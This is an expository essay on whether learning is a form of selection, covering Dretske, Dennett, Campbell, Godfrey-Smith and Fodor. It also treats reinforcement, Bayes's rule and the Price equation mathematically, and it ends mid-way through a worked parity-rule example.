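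Suppose a bird is learning to find seeds, and some state of its brain occurs mostly when there is a seed in front of it. Pecking during that state gets the bird a seed nine times out of ten, while pecking at other times gets it one only once in ten. By the law of effect, the state becomes connected with pecking. The state then triggers pecks by ordinary electrical means, but it acquired that power because it indicated seeds. If it had occurred just as often over bare ground, pecking during it would have produced seeds no more often than pecking at any other time. Dretske says that the state now has the function of indicating seeds, and he counts it as a simple belief that there is a seed. The belief can be false, as when the bird pecks at a pebble. He treats desires similarly, as inner states that make particular outcomes rewarding, so hunger counts as a desire for food because it makes food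 a reinforcer.

On Dretske's account, a history of reward explains why a belief influences behaviour, and the belief explains the behaviour. Skinner was therefore right that rewards shape behaviour, but wrong to conclude that beliefs don't help explain it. Dretske also has a principled reason not to attribute beliefs to the digger wasp. Natural selection among her ancestors connected her brain states to her movements, and what those states indicate to her individually played no part in forming that connection.

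Dennett argued against Dretske because he wanted to derive the content of animals' states from evolution. Bennett thinks either learning or evolution is enough, which seems right if the question is only what makes intentional predictions reliable. A harder problem for Dretske's account is to specify exactly what a belief is about. During the bird's training, seeds were also small, round and edible, and rewards would have built the same connection if its brain state had indicated only small round things. The bird's reward history therefore does not determine whether it believes that there is a seed or just something small and round. Latent learning is also awkward for Dretske, since Tolman's rats seem to have learned the layout of a maze before any food had connected that knowledge with their movements.

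### Does the law of effect explain anything?

Skinner accused mentalists of giving empty explanations, like saying that a drug causes sleep because it has a sleep-producing power. Dennett made the same accusation against Skinner's imagined histories, and Cummins makes it against the law of effect itself. He asks whether the law explains why a pigeon pecks faster when pecks bring food, or "just restate[s] the phenomenon in more general terms", and he thinks it only restates it. Johann Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, but nobody thinks it explains them. People predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and his explanation did not improve the predictions. Cummins also points out that most psychological laws are called effects, and that an effect is something to explain.

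In his view, psychologists explain an ability by analysing it into simpler ones, much as Dennett's programmer discharges her homunculi. Effects help show which analysis is right. A machine that multiplies by repeated addition takes about twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12, but one that uses the method taught in schools does not, so the timing shows which method each machine uses.

Cummins is right that the law of effect does not explain how food changes a pigeon, but his comparison with opium is too harsh. When we say that opium has a sleep-producing power, we mention only the sleep, but when we say that a pigeon pecks a key because food followed its earlier pecks, we mention a separate event. Without that food, the pigeon might be turning in circles instead. The reward history therefore helps explain why the bird does one thing rather than another, which is what Skinner's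 histories and Darwin's were meant to explain.

Cummins is not satisfied with explanations in terms of beliefs and desires either. He cites Leibniz, who imagined walking into a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only parts that push one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Similarly, when we look into a brain we find synapses but nothing we recognise as a belief. An account in terms of beliefs might predict everything Tom did and still describe a way of producing his behaviour that his brain does not use. A psychologist who cites either Tom's wish to go to Macy's or his earlier bus rides still has to explain how his brain gets him onto the bus.

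## Whether all learning is trial and error

In a 1960 paper on creative thought, the American psychologist Donald Campbell claimed that every gain in knowledge comes from some form of trial and error, a process he called blind variation and selective retention. Dennett later turned the stages of his 1975 argument into a well-known classification of minds. The strongest reason to doubt both of them, given by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, is that one of the most common kinds of animal learning does not seem to involve trial and error.

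### Campbell's theory and its rival

Campbell applied his theory of variation and selection wherever one thing comes to fit another. According to Cziko (2000), in *Evolution Within the Body*, he used it to explain how perceptions come to fit objects, solutions to fit problems and scientific theories to fit the universe. Parts of the idea predate Campbell. The economist Stanley Jevons wrote in 1874 that great minds probably make more mistakes than lesser ones because they make more guesses.

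Campbell's main addition was the idea that an easy, safe search can replace a laborious or dangerous one. If you put food behind a fence, a hungry chicken rushes about until it happens on a spot where it can see the way round. A chimpanzee looks the situation over and then walks round. On Campbell's theory, the chimpanzee has tried and rejected some routes in its head. People certainly do this when they solve a printed maze by eye, since they notice themselves running into dead ends and going back. The evidence for chimpanzees is weaker, because observers see only the route the animal takes.

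The alternative to a selective process is an instructive one, in which the environment shapes the result directly. Scientists have proposed both kinds of process to explain how the body makes antibodies, which have to match the shape of an invading substance. Animals can make antibodies even against artificial substances that none of their ancestors ever met. In the 1930s some chemists proposed that the substance acts as a template and moulds the antibody. In the 1950s the immunologist Niels Jerne proposed instead that the body already has a varied stock of antibodies, and that the substance causes the ones that happen to fit it to multiply. Unlike the template theory, his theory explained why antibodies made late in an infection fit better than early ones, and immunologists adopted it.

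Immunologists settled the question by studying antibodies, but Campbell did no comparable experiments on thinking, which Cziko gives as the reason the theory had little influence on mainstream psychology. Cziko collects some later evidence, including an experiment in which people had to invent useful objects from a set of shapes. They produced their best and most imaginative inventions when the experimenters had picked both the shapes and the purpose at random. This is evidence that variety helps, but it doesn't show that people need it to find good ideas.

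Researchers in machine learning make a related distinction between evaluative and instructive feedback. If a violin pupil plays a note and her teacher says "six out of ten", the feedback is evaluative. The pupil knows how well she did but not what would have been better, so she has to try something else. If the teacher plays the correct note for her to copy, the feedback is instructive. A system that learns from corrected examples also doesn't need to discover the right answer by trying things, since somebody supplies it. Some textbooks still describe this as trial and error, because the system uses its errors.

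### Dennett's four kinds of creature

In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) arranged creatures in a Tower of Generate-and-Test. The behaviour of Darwinian creatures, on the ground floor, improves only through natural selection. Skinnerian creatures, on the next floor, also learn from the consequences of their own actions. Popperian creatures test possible actions internally and drop the worst ones before acting. Gregorian creatures, named after the British psychologist Richard Gregory, improve their thinking with tools that others have designed, above all words.

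Dennett repeated the scheme in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and developed it in *Kinds of Minds* (1996). The later book explains that a Popperian creature's inner environment must hold accurate information in a form that can stop a bad move, but need not be a copy of the outside world. Pilots can learn to handle emergencies by using a flight simulator or reading a book, and either is much better than experimenting in the air. Some of this information may be in the body. A baby who has just learned to crawl will not cross a sheet of glass above a drop, although it has never fallen, and a person who feels dizzy at the thought of doing something will probably not do it.

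Gregory's example of a useful tool was a pair of scissors. Designing them took intelligence, and they make whoever receives them more capable of doing clever things. Dennett argues that words work the same way, improving both the ideas a person produces and the tests she puts them through. A Gregorian creature can therefore use the results of trial and error that other people carried out long ago.

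Dennett called the tower "outrageously oversimplified" from the start, and didn't think its floors matched distinct periods of evolution. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) described all four creatures as caricatures, but he repeated in full his claim that something like natural selection has to recur in any account of learning or intelligence that does not beg the question.

Classical conditioning, which Pavlov studied in dogs, has no floor of its own in Dennett's tower. He groups it with operant conditioning under the name "ABC learning", after associationism, behaviourism and connectionism. He traces all three to David Hume's idea that thoughts which occur together become linked, and treats them as models of one simple kind of learning.

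### Learning that does not select

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, argues that Dennett has merged classical conditioning with trial-and-error learning, although the two are very different. He puts classical conditioning on a separate floor of Dennett's tower, between the Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures, and calls the animals capable of it Humean creatures. A dog that learns to salivate at a bell already salivates at food because of evolution, and the regular sequence of bell and food is enough to attach the same response to the bell. This process is instructive, since the dog does not try several responses to the bell and keep the one that is rewarded.

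The two kinds of learning also need different mechanisms. Godfrey-Smith describes a circuit of three nerve cells that is enough for simple classical conditioning. Cell A responds to food and makes cell C fire, which causes salivation. Cell B responds to the bell and is only weakly connected to C. When the bell and food come together, B is active while A is making C fire. If connections between cells that fire together grow stronger, B will eventually be able to make C fire without food. The circuit does not register whether salivating benefits the animal. Instrumental learning requires the animal to register the results of its actions and use them to guide what it does next, and no circuit as simple as this one can do that.

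The distribution of the two kinds of learning among animals seems to reflect this difference. Godfrey-Smith relies on a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng. Experimenters have found classical conditioning in nearly every group of animals with a left and a right side, including a nematode worm with only 302 nerve cells. The few exceptions include millipedes, barnacles and sea squirts. One report describes it in a sea anemone, which belongs to a much older branch. Experimenters have found instrumental learning in many fewer groups. Bees, crabs, crickets and some molluscs can do it, but the review lists no reports of it in spiders, wasps or any kind of worm, although spiders, wasps, and earthworms and their relatives can all learn by classical conditioning.

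On this evidence, every group that learns from reward also learns by classical conditioning, but some groups that learn by classical conditioning do not learn from reward. Godfrey-Smith infers that classical conditioning probably evolved first, perhaps 600 million years ago or earlier, and that instrumental learning arose later and more than once. If so, natural selection first produced a kind of learning that does not itself work by selection.

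The inference is reasonable but far from secure. The review covers what experimenters have demonstrated, and a gap may mean that nobody looked, that somebody used the wrong stimuli, or that a failed experiment was never published. Godfrey-Smith gives the gaps some weight when biologists have studied an animal thoroughly, as they have the nematode. But the nematode is a doubtful case, because it learns to avoid food that has made it ill, much like Garcia's rats. Anemones are doubtful too, because those that lose a fight become less bold afterwards, and not only in fights, which might mean that they have learned from a bad result. Instrumental learning may also have evolved early and then been lost in many groups.

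Whether classical conditioning came before or after instrumental learning matters less to Dennett's argument than to his tower, where each floor is supposed to build on the one below. Either way, if classical conditioning is learning without selection, it is a counterexample to the claim that all learning involves selection.

A more serious objection is that the two kinds of learning may not be separable. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs points out that most experiments fit either description. A rat that presses a lever for food might be learning that the experience of pressing predicts food, just as a dog learns that a bell predicts food. Godfrey-Smith replies that this knowledge alone would not make the rat press. The bell rings whatever the dog does, but the lever goes down only if something makes the rat press it. An animal capable only of classical conditioning could expect food whenever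 the lever happened to go down, but would have no reason to press it again. Conversely, an animal that could not tell good results from bad ones could still learn that one event follows another. Real animals mostly mix the two kinds of learning, but these imaginary extremes show that the difference is more than a matter of description.

### The bar for Popperian creatures

Godfrey-Smith also objects to how broadly Dennett applies his next category, Popperian creatures. Dennett includes mammals, birds, reptiles, fish and even many invertebrates, because they use information from their surroundings to sort their options before acting. Godfrey-Smith replies that classical conditioning would be enough to meet that standard. A rat that keeps away from a smell because a shock has always followed it avoids a bad move without testing any moves. Selection takes place inside the animal only if something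 in it works out what a possible action would lead to. He thinks that people clearly do this, and that it is uncertain whether any other animal does, though some mammals and birds may.

This criticism also applies to the 1975 paper, which defined the inner environment as any region that affects the brain's possible ways of controlling behaviour and is affected by them. A region that blocked certain movements whenever a certain smell was present would fit that definition, although it would filter movements without evaluating their consequences.

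In a 2018 reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, Dennett accepts that there are intermediate cases. He suggests that some options immediately attract or disgust an animal, and that it can rank its options by these feelings without having a model of the world. He describes the rat that avoids food after being ill once as having "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model", and notes that it is easy to fool. This comes close to what Godfrey-Smith wanted him to admit, but Dennett does not say how good a substitute must be before the animal counts as Popperian.

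An experiment by Alex Taylor and colleagues (2014), which Godfrey-Smith reports, shows a gap between learning from reward and understanding cause and effect. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. By classical conditioning, it could learn to look for fruit whenever the wind blows. If it happened to shake the branch itself and got fruit, it could learn to shake branches. But an animal that understood the cause could shake the branch after only watching the wind do it. Taylor's team built a puzzle box that gave New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children a similar chance. The children saw what they could do and did it, but the crows never did, although they repeated whatever had already brought them food.

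The children's behaviour was neither classical conditioning nor a response to reward, but they may have run through some possible actions in their heads, which would be inner trial and error. Godfrey-Smith leaves open whether an animal could understand causes without such inner experiments. He also doubts that the abilities above the Skinnerian floor form a tower at all. Bees make maps of their surroundings and can learn rules such as "choose the larger one", but may have no rich idea of cause. Stingrays and tortoises can imitate. In *Some different ways to think*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan calls the tower a helpful framework and offers a similarly rough one of her own, which focuses on how inner representations develop.

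### Does following a fixed rule count as selecting?

In his argument about where new designs come from, Dennett treated anything that arrives from outside as something the learner accepts or rejects by standards it already has. Classical conditioning shows why this step is weak. Suppose a dog has heard a bell ten times and got food after seven of them, and now expects food after the bell about 70 per cent of the time. The bells and the food are undesigned as far as the dog is concerned, but a dog that follows this rule learns by keeping a tally, without producing candidate expectations or rejecting any.

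In the kind of selection that Dennett compared with Darwin's, variants arise and some last because of what they lead to. The rule does not select in this way. One could say that it "selects" in another sense, because it depends on bells and food and not on, say, the colour of the experimenter's coat. But a thermometer also selects in that sense, since its reading depends on temperature and not on noise.

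Dennett has a better case with the more sophisticated forms of classical conditioning. Many animals respond not only to whether a bell and food occur together but also to whether food is less likely without the bell, so an accidental pairing has little lasting effect. Dennett might call the pairing a candidate and the comparison a test. In one experiment that Godfrey-Smith describes, rats drank a sweet mixture of orange and lime, and then an unsweetened drink that tasted only of lime. Afterwards they preferred orange more strongly than rats whose lime drink had been sweet. They seemed to have worked out, without tasting orange again, that the sugar had come with it.

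Nothing in the experiment shows that these rats ever had two hypotheses to choose between. They could be described as rejecting the hypothesis that lime meant sugar, but a fixed calculation from what they had tasted would produce the same preference. If every calculation whose result depends on the evidence counts as a test, the necessity claim amounts only to the idea that a learner must respond to experience in some orderly way, which no one would dispute.

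Dennett can reply that the rule itself needs an explanation. There are countless possible rules for turning experience into behaviour, most of them useless, and natural selection is the obvious explanation of why dogs have a good one. *The Principle of Blind Variation* makes the same reply on Campbell's behalf. It concedes that people who tackle a practical problem do not try things at random, but argues that their expectations about what will work come from earlier trial and error.

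The reply also fits Dennett's later picture of the mind. *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?* (Dennett, 2001) calls any product of earlier trial and error that speeds up later design work a "crane". A "skyhook" would be a miraculous source of good design that nobody could explain in this way. Dennett thinks a mind is a crane made of smaller cranes, so it can find good designs quickly without a skyhook. Classical conditioning would then be one of the smaller cranes.

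The reply is probably true, but it replaces the original claim with a weaker one. In 1975 Dennett held that every genuine case of learning involves generate-and-test on at least one level. The weaker claim is that anything able to learn has selection somewhere in its ancestry. A biologist can accept this and still explain everything a nematode learns without mentioning trial and error in the nematode. The weaker claim still rules out learners that were well designed from the beginning for no reason, but most of Dennett's opponents don't think such learners exist.

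Ancestry also cannot account for everything the dog has learned. Natural selection may have given it a good rule for linking events, but its ancestors did not evolve among bells that announced dinner, so it learned that connection from its own surroundings. Dennett illustrates the distinction with a story about a Dr Frankenstein who builds a robot, Spakesheare, which then writes a play called *Spamlet*. If the text was already in the robot's memory, Frankenstein is the author. If the robot had to search its memories, combining scenes and discarding most of them, it deserves much of the credit. By the same reasoning, evolution deserves credit for the dog's ability to learn about bells, but not for its knowledge that this bell means dinner.

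In a model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, learning without trial and error depends on trial and error in a different way. Everybody in the population at first learns how to behave by trying things out, which reduces their fitness somewhat. An individual who copies the others avoids this loss and behaves just as well, so copying spreads. But the environment sometimes changes, and once most individuals are copiers, they mostly copy one another and their behaviour goes out of date. The trial-and-error learners then do better and become more common again. The population settles at a mixture in which, as Godfrey-Smith reports, the average individual is no better off than if copying had never appeared. The copier's learning is instructive, but it works only as long as others nearby are still testing. The model doesn't show that discovery always requires trial and error, though, because Rogers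 gave the population no other way of finding anything out.

Some evidence suggests that inheritance is not always selective. In 2014 Brian Dias and Kerry Ressler reported that mice trained to fear a smell passed the fear through their sperm to their offspring and grand-offspring. If the finding holds up, a caveat Godfrey-Smith adds, something an animal learned by an instructive process can reach its descendants without any selection among variants.

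Dennett acknowledges that a theory can be stretched too far. He recalls the Freudians of the 1950s and 1960s, who insisted on seeing everything in Freud's terms and found that by the time their theory could accommodate everything, little of Freud was left in it. He thinks a careful Darwinism can avoid this. But if a dog's tally of bells and dinners counts as "selection" because of something that happened to its ancestors, calling it selection explains very little about the dog.

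### How blind variation has to be

The appeal to ancestry creates a further difficulty for Campbell, because if earlier successes have taught someone where to look, it is hard to see in what sense her guesses are still blind. Campbell counted guesses as blind only if the right one was no likelier to come at one point in the series than at another, and only if a new guess did not use the direction of the last error. Blind guesses need not be random. A radar beam that sweeps the whole sky in a fixed order is blind in his sense, because it is no more likely to point at an aeroplane on one part of its sweep than on another. An archer who misses to the left and then aims further right fails the second condition, as does anybody who turns down a shower that is too hot.

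Skinner, too, wanted variation without any aim. In a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 52* (2024), he wrote that Thorndike's law "came close" to the idea of variation and selection, but complained that Thorndike's experiment made the variations look like trials and the consequences like errors.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has been the main defender of Campbell's view of creativity. His opponents, who include the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Robert Weisberg, argue that experts mostly use their knowledge to produce promising ideas from the start. According to the lecture slides *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2021), the dispute also divides philosophers. Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* became a test case. Simonton found that they did not approach the finished painting steadily, although one would expect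 them to if Picasso had known what he was aiming for. Weisberg emphasised that the overall composition was already present in some of the earliest sketches. Both observations can be true, since a painter may know roughly what picture he wants and still have to work out details, such as the position of the horse's head, by drawing.

Picasso claimed, "Je ne cherche pas; je trouve" (I don't seek, I find). Dennett does not believe him, and mentions an exhibition in Valencia where he saw dozens of Picasso's drawings on a single theme, all signed and sold. The drawings are good evidence that Picasso explored many versions, but not that he explored them blindly. That he could sell every version suggests his guesses were rather good.

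Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, blamed both sides for never defining blindness or creativity properly. He describes an idea by three numbers between 0 and 1. One is the probability p that the person will come up with it at the start, another is its eventual usefulness u, and the last, v, measures how far the person already knows how useful it is. He then defines

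sightedness = p × u × v

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v).

When a plumber fits a standard washer to a dripping tap, her idea is useful, was likely to occur to her, and was already known to be useful. If all three values are 0.9, the idea's sightedness is about 0.73 and its creativity about 0.01. For an equally useful idea that was unlikely to occur to her and that she had no particular reason to trust, p and v might both be 0.1, and the two scores would swap.

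These definitions make blindness a matter of degree, which is an improvement on arguing about whether ideas are blind or not. But they also guarantee the result in the paper's subtitle, that creativity is inversely related to sightedness, because a highly sighted idea must have high values of p and v, and these make creativity low by definition. The formula can't show whether the ideas people admire as creative are the ones whose value their inventors could not foresee. Simonton had already allowed in an earlier paper, *Creativity as cognitive selection* (2001), that creativity involves more than one cognitive process.

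Dennett's argument assumes less blindness than Campbell's did, since it requires only that the learner's existing design does not determine which candidate is right. The case for trial and error is sound to this extent: someone who doesn't know an answer cannot produce it on purpose, and she can find it by guessing and checking. But she can also be told the answer or work it out by applying a rule to what she observes. Whether guesses are blind is irrelevant in those cases because she doesn't have to guess.

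### Turning the comparison against Darwin

Dennett and Campbell both take Darwin's theory as the model of a successful explanation and try to extend it to learning. In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini used the comparison against Darwin's theory. They argued that natural selection and operant conditioning are theories of the same form, that Skinner's theory had failed, and that Darwin's was in trouble for the same reasons.

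One of those reasons is that Skinner paid too little attention to what was inside the animal. The Brelands' pigs and Garcia's rats showed that a species' make-up strongly affects what it can learn. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argued that genes and embryonic development similarly restrict which bodies can arise, so the environment explains much less about them than Darwinians suppose. Biologists accept that these restrictions exist and have long studied them. But selection can still act on a restricted supply of variants, just as the pigs could still learn to carry coins for food despite their rooting. Biologists have to work out case by case how much of an animal's form the restrictions explain and how much selection explains.

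Their other, more philosophical argument concerns traits that occur together. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Every ancestor whose heart pumped also had a heart that thumped, so the two traits had the same record of survival. Yet biologists say that selection favoured hearts *for* pumping, and Fodor asked what could make this true. A breeder might intend to select for pumping, but natural selection involves no intentions. A scientific law could settle the matter by fixing what would have happened if hearts had pumped without thumping, but he thought there were no general laws about which traits succeed, because success depends so much on circumstances.

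A history of rewards leaves the same kind of question open, as in Dretske's example of the bird and its small round seeds. But if a pigeon has learned to peck a red triangle, an experimenter can show it a red square to find out whether the colour or the shape matters to it. Nobody can run a similar test on our ancestors by giving them silent hearts.

The usual reply is that causes settle the question, without any mind or general law. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this in 1984 with a child's toy, a closed tube of balls with perforated shelves that let only the smallest balls drop to the bottom. The smallest balls are all green, so shaking the toy collects green balls at the bottom, but they got there because they were small. Similarly, pumping carries oxygen round the body and thumping does not, so hearts spread because they pump. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher replied similarly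 in their review of the book. This reply works well whenever the two traits have different effects, but it doesn't decide whether a frog's brain evolved to detect flies or small dark moving things if these were always the same objects in the frog's surroundings. Dennett accepts that such questions may have no exact answer.

Fodor also suspected that natural selection is close to a tautology, since it seems to amount to the claim that the traits which help animals survive are the ones that survive. Critics had made the same objection to the law of effect, and a similar reply is possible. Experimenters learned to use prior measurements to predict what would reinforce an animal, and biologists can often work out which beak shape will crack a hard seed before they count the survivors.

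If Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini were right, Dennett would lose his only example of a theory that explains good design without assuming a designer. He would also lose his reply about ancestry, which relies on natural selection to explain why animals have good rules for learning. But they offered no other explanation of good design and admitted they did not know what the mechanism of evolution was.

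## What mathematics says about selection and learning

Dennett, Campbell and Fodor all compared learning with natural selection in words. Economists and biologists have written both processes as equations, which make it possible to check how exact the comparison is and whether selection could do everything that other kinds of learning do.

### Reward and the replicator equation

In 1973 the economist John Cross proposed a variant of Bush and Mosteller's formula in which a larger reward produces a larger change. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that a learner takes an action whose probability is p and receives a reward r. Then

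p becomes p + r(1 − p),

and the probability of every other action shrinks by the fraction r, which keeps the total at one.

An action's probability therefore rises when the learner takes that action and falls when it takes another and gets a reward. Write pᵢ for the probability of action i, rᵢ for its average reward, and R for the average reward over all the actions, weighted by how often the learner takes them. With probability pᵢ the learner takes action i, and pᵢ rises by rᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on average. The other actions contribute R − pᵢrᵢ to the average reward, and they reduce pᵢ in proportion. The expected change in pᵢ is therefore

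pᵢrᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − pᵢ(R − pᵢrᵢ) = pᵢ(rᵢ − R).

Suppose a rat is equally likely to press either of two levers, and the left one gives a reward of 0.8 and the right one 0.2. If the rat presses left, the probability of pressing left rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If it presses right, that probability falls to 0.4. The average of the two is 0.65, a gain of 0.15. The formula gives the same gain, 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5).

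Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to describe natural selection. For them, pᵢ is the share of a population that belongs to type i, and rᵢ is the rate at which that type reproduces. A type spreads if it reproduces faster than average. Dennett compared stimulus-response pairs to a population that reinforcers select from. For a learner that follows Cross's rule, the comparison is exact, at least on average.

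A single learner can stray far from the average. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, showed that its actual path approaches the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit, where each reward has a tiny effect and there are correspondingly many trials. If the steps are a hundredth of their former size and the rat gets 100 trials, the probability of pressing left will usually end up between about 0.62 and 0.67. If the steps are ten times smaller again and there are 1,000 trials, it will usually end up between about 0.64 and 0.65. The result holds for any fixed stretch of time but does not show where the learning finally ends.

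In the replicator equation, the better lever always prevails in the end, but with full-sized steps a rat can settle on the worse one by chance. If a rat happens to press the worse lever, on the right, on its first trial, its probability of pressing right again rises to 0.6, and further right presses raise it to 0.68 and then 0.744. About one rat in twenty will press right on the first trial and never try the left lever. In small biological populations, a worse variant can likewise take over by luck.

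Rules that share the replicator limit can also differ when their steps are not small. If two types leave offspring in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2, the better one goes from half the population to 80 per cent in one generation, whereas the rat's expected probability rises only to 65 per cent. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, compare a model of biological competition, a model in which people imitate one another, and a standard algorithm for learning from repeated decisions. All three have the replicator equation as their limit, but with larger steps they can behave very differently even in simple games with two choices, with some settling down and others becoming chaotic. The comparison with evolution is therefore exact for slow learning but only approximate for an animal that changes its behaviour a great deal after one reward.

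### A population of behaviours

When a learner follows Cross's rule, its probabilities change like the proportions in an evolving population, but the learner need not contain a population. In *A computational model of selection by consequences* (2004), the psychologist Jack McDowell simulated a creature that does contain a population of behaviours, which reproduce and mutate over many generations.

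*Computational Model of Selection by Consequences* (Kulubekova, 2012) describes the standard version. The creature has 100 behaviours at any time, each a whole number from 0 to 1,023 stored as ten binary digits. Numbers from 471 to 511 might count as pecks at a left key, numbers from 512 to 552 as pecks at a right key, and the rest as other behaviours such as preening or walking about. At each moment the creature performs one of its 100 behaviours at random. If this brings a reward, behaviours similar to the rewarded one are more likely to become parents. Otherwise the program picks parents at random. Each child takes some digits from each of two parents, a few children mutate, and the children replace the whole repertoire.

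The creature's behaviour followed the matching law, although McDowell had not programmed the law into it. When one class of behaviours was rewarded, the response rate followed Herrnstein's curve, which fitted better than several others of similar shape over a wide range of mutation rates. In 2008 McDowell and three colleagues, including Kulubekova, tried two keys. The ratio of pecks equalled the ratio of rewards raised to a power of about 0.8, which is also typical of live animals. If the left key produced rewards nine times as often as the right one, the creature would peck it about 5.8 times as often.

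Kulubekova, whose doctoral work McDowell supervised, then tested the creature in an experiment that other researchers had run on pigeons. The ratio of rewards on the two keys changed several times a session without warning, between 27 to 1 and 1 to 27. Like the pigeons, the creature adjusted within a few rewards, and it adjusted further when rewards were more frequent. It also switched towards whichever key had just given a reward. In pigeons this preference fades over the next few pecks, but in the simulation it faded only on keys that gave rewards very often. She concluded that the results were strong evidence for an account of behaviour based on selection.

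They are good evidence that selection can produce such behaviour, but weaker evidence that it does so in pigeons, because other mechanisms also produce matching. *Bayesian deterministic decision making* derives it from an animal that reasons about its chances of reward and does not choose at random. *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* derives it from a model of how dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, steers an animal towards reward. *The active time model of concurrent choice* requires any acceptable model of these experiments to produce matching, and also compares four models on finer details, such as how long an animal stays with one option before switching.

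*Why Do Individuals Seek Information?* objects that earlier theories of this sort relied on a formal analogy between learning and natural selection without connecting the two. In McDowell's simulation, for example, the experimenter simply decides which numbers bring a reward. The paper favours a theory by Matthias Borgstede and Frank Eggert in which reinforcers are events that statistically predict an animal's evolutionary fitness. This is close to Dennett's account of why food is rewarding, but adds statistics. The original version assumed that all animals in a population were alike. In *Behavioral selection in structured populations*, Borgstede (2024) extends it to populations whose members differ.

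### Bayes's rule has the same form

The algebra of selection also appears in Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability that involves neither reproduction nor reward. A reasoner can use the rule to revise her confidence in several hypotheses when new evidence arrives. She multiplies her confidence in each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

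Suppose a woman has a bag of balls and thinks it equally likely that 80 per cent of them are white or that only 20 per cent are. She draws a white ball. Her confidence in the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If half the birds on an island have thick feathers, and 80 per cent of these survive the winter compared with 20 per cent of the rest, then by the same calculation thick-feathered birds make up 0.8 of the population in spring. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the change in both cases as q(w − 1), where q is the confidence or share and w is the success of the hypothesis or type relative to the average. In both examples w is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so q rises by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

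Someone who agrees with Dennett might welcome this, since it makes reasoning from evidence look like a contest in which poor hypotheses die out. But a rat that presses the left lever learns nothing about the right one, whereas a single white ball changes the woman's confidence in every hypothesis she is considering. Bayes's rule also has no way of generating new hypotheses. If she had never thought of a bag in which half the balls are white, no number of draws would add that hypothesis to her list.

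A more serious difficulty is that one can often describe the same learning with or without competing hypotheses. The dog in the previous section heard a bell ten times and got food after seven of them. Suppose it started by treating every possible rate of food, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely, and then applied Bayes's rule. It would now expect food with a probability of two thirds. Another dog might count feedings and bells, add one to the first number and two to the second, and divide the first by the second. It would get 8/12, also two thirds, and the two dogs would continue to agree whatever happened next. The first dog chooses among infinitely many hypotheses, while the second stores two numbers and has nothing to select from. If the form of the equation were enough to make learning selective, the second dog would be selecting too.

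### Frank's general law

Frank fits most learning algorithms into a single equation. He starts from the Price equation, which biologists use to divide a change in an average into two parts. An average can change because the shares of different variants change, or because the variants themselves do:

change in average = (change in shares × old values) + (new shares × change in values),

where one adds up each product over all the variants.

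Suppose that half of a rat's lever presses have a force of 10 grams and half have a force of 20, so that the average is 15. If rewards for hard presses raise their share to three quarters, the average rises to 17.5. If the experimenter instead makes the lever stiffer, so that the rat presses 2.5 grams harder every time, the average also rises to 17.5. In the Price equation, the whole change falls under the first term when rewards cause it and under the second when the stiffer lever does. The equation is true of both changes, but only the change caused by rewards involves selection. Frank himself says that the forms of the Price equation are "simply notational descriptions for change", and that his own law "is not an empirical hypothesis".

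Under that law, the change in whatever an algorithm adjusts is a force multiplied by a scaling factor, plus a bias and random noise. The force is usually the slope of performance, or how much performance improves for a small change in what is being adjusted. In natural selection, the scaling factor is the variation in the population. When the rat's harder presses become more common, their relative success is 1.5 and that of the softer ones is 0.5, so success rises by 0.1 per gram. The scaling factor is the variance of the presses, which is 25, and 25 × 0.1 gives the change of 2.5 grams. If a rat always pressed equally hard, the variance would be zero and reward could not change how hard it pressed.

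The same law covers Newton's method, which finds the highest point of a curve while keeping only one value at a time. Suppose performance is 100 − (x − 7)² and x is now 3. The slope there is 8. The curve bends at a rate of 2, so the scaling factor is 1/2 and the method changes x by 8 × 1/2 = 4. This reaches the best value, 7, in one step. The method calculates which way to go and how far, without trying any alternatives. Frank places such methods at the opposite end of a spectrum from natural selection.

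The law is useful for comparing and designing algorithms. It doesn't support Dennett's argument, because the shared equation could show that all learning is selection only if Newton's method counted as selection. If selection were defined that broadly, the necessity claim would rule out almost nothing, as with the dog's tally.

### A rule that scores cannot reveal

Suppose a panel has three switches, some of which control a lamp. Flipping any one of those switches always turns the lamp on or off, as in a hallway with a switch at each end. The lamp is on when an odd number of the switches that control it are up, which mathematicians call a parity rule. Anyone who could touch the panel would find the rule by flipping the switches one at a time, but Maria can only watch while somebody else sets all three at random.

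Switches 1 and 3 control the lamp, though Maria doesn't know this. She writes a₁ = 1 if switch 1 has an effect and a₁ = 0 if it has none, and does the same for the others. Since only odd and even matter, she counts 1 + 1 as 0. She makes three observations:

- With switches 1 and 2 up, the lamp is on, so a₁ + a₂ = 1.
- With switches 2 and 3 up, the lamp is on, so a₂ + a₃ = 1.
- With all three up, the lamp is off, so a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0.

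The first and third equations differ only in a₃, and their totals differ, so a₃ must be 1. The second equation then gives a₂ = 0, and the first gives a₁ = 1.

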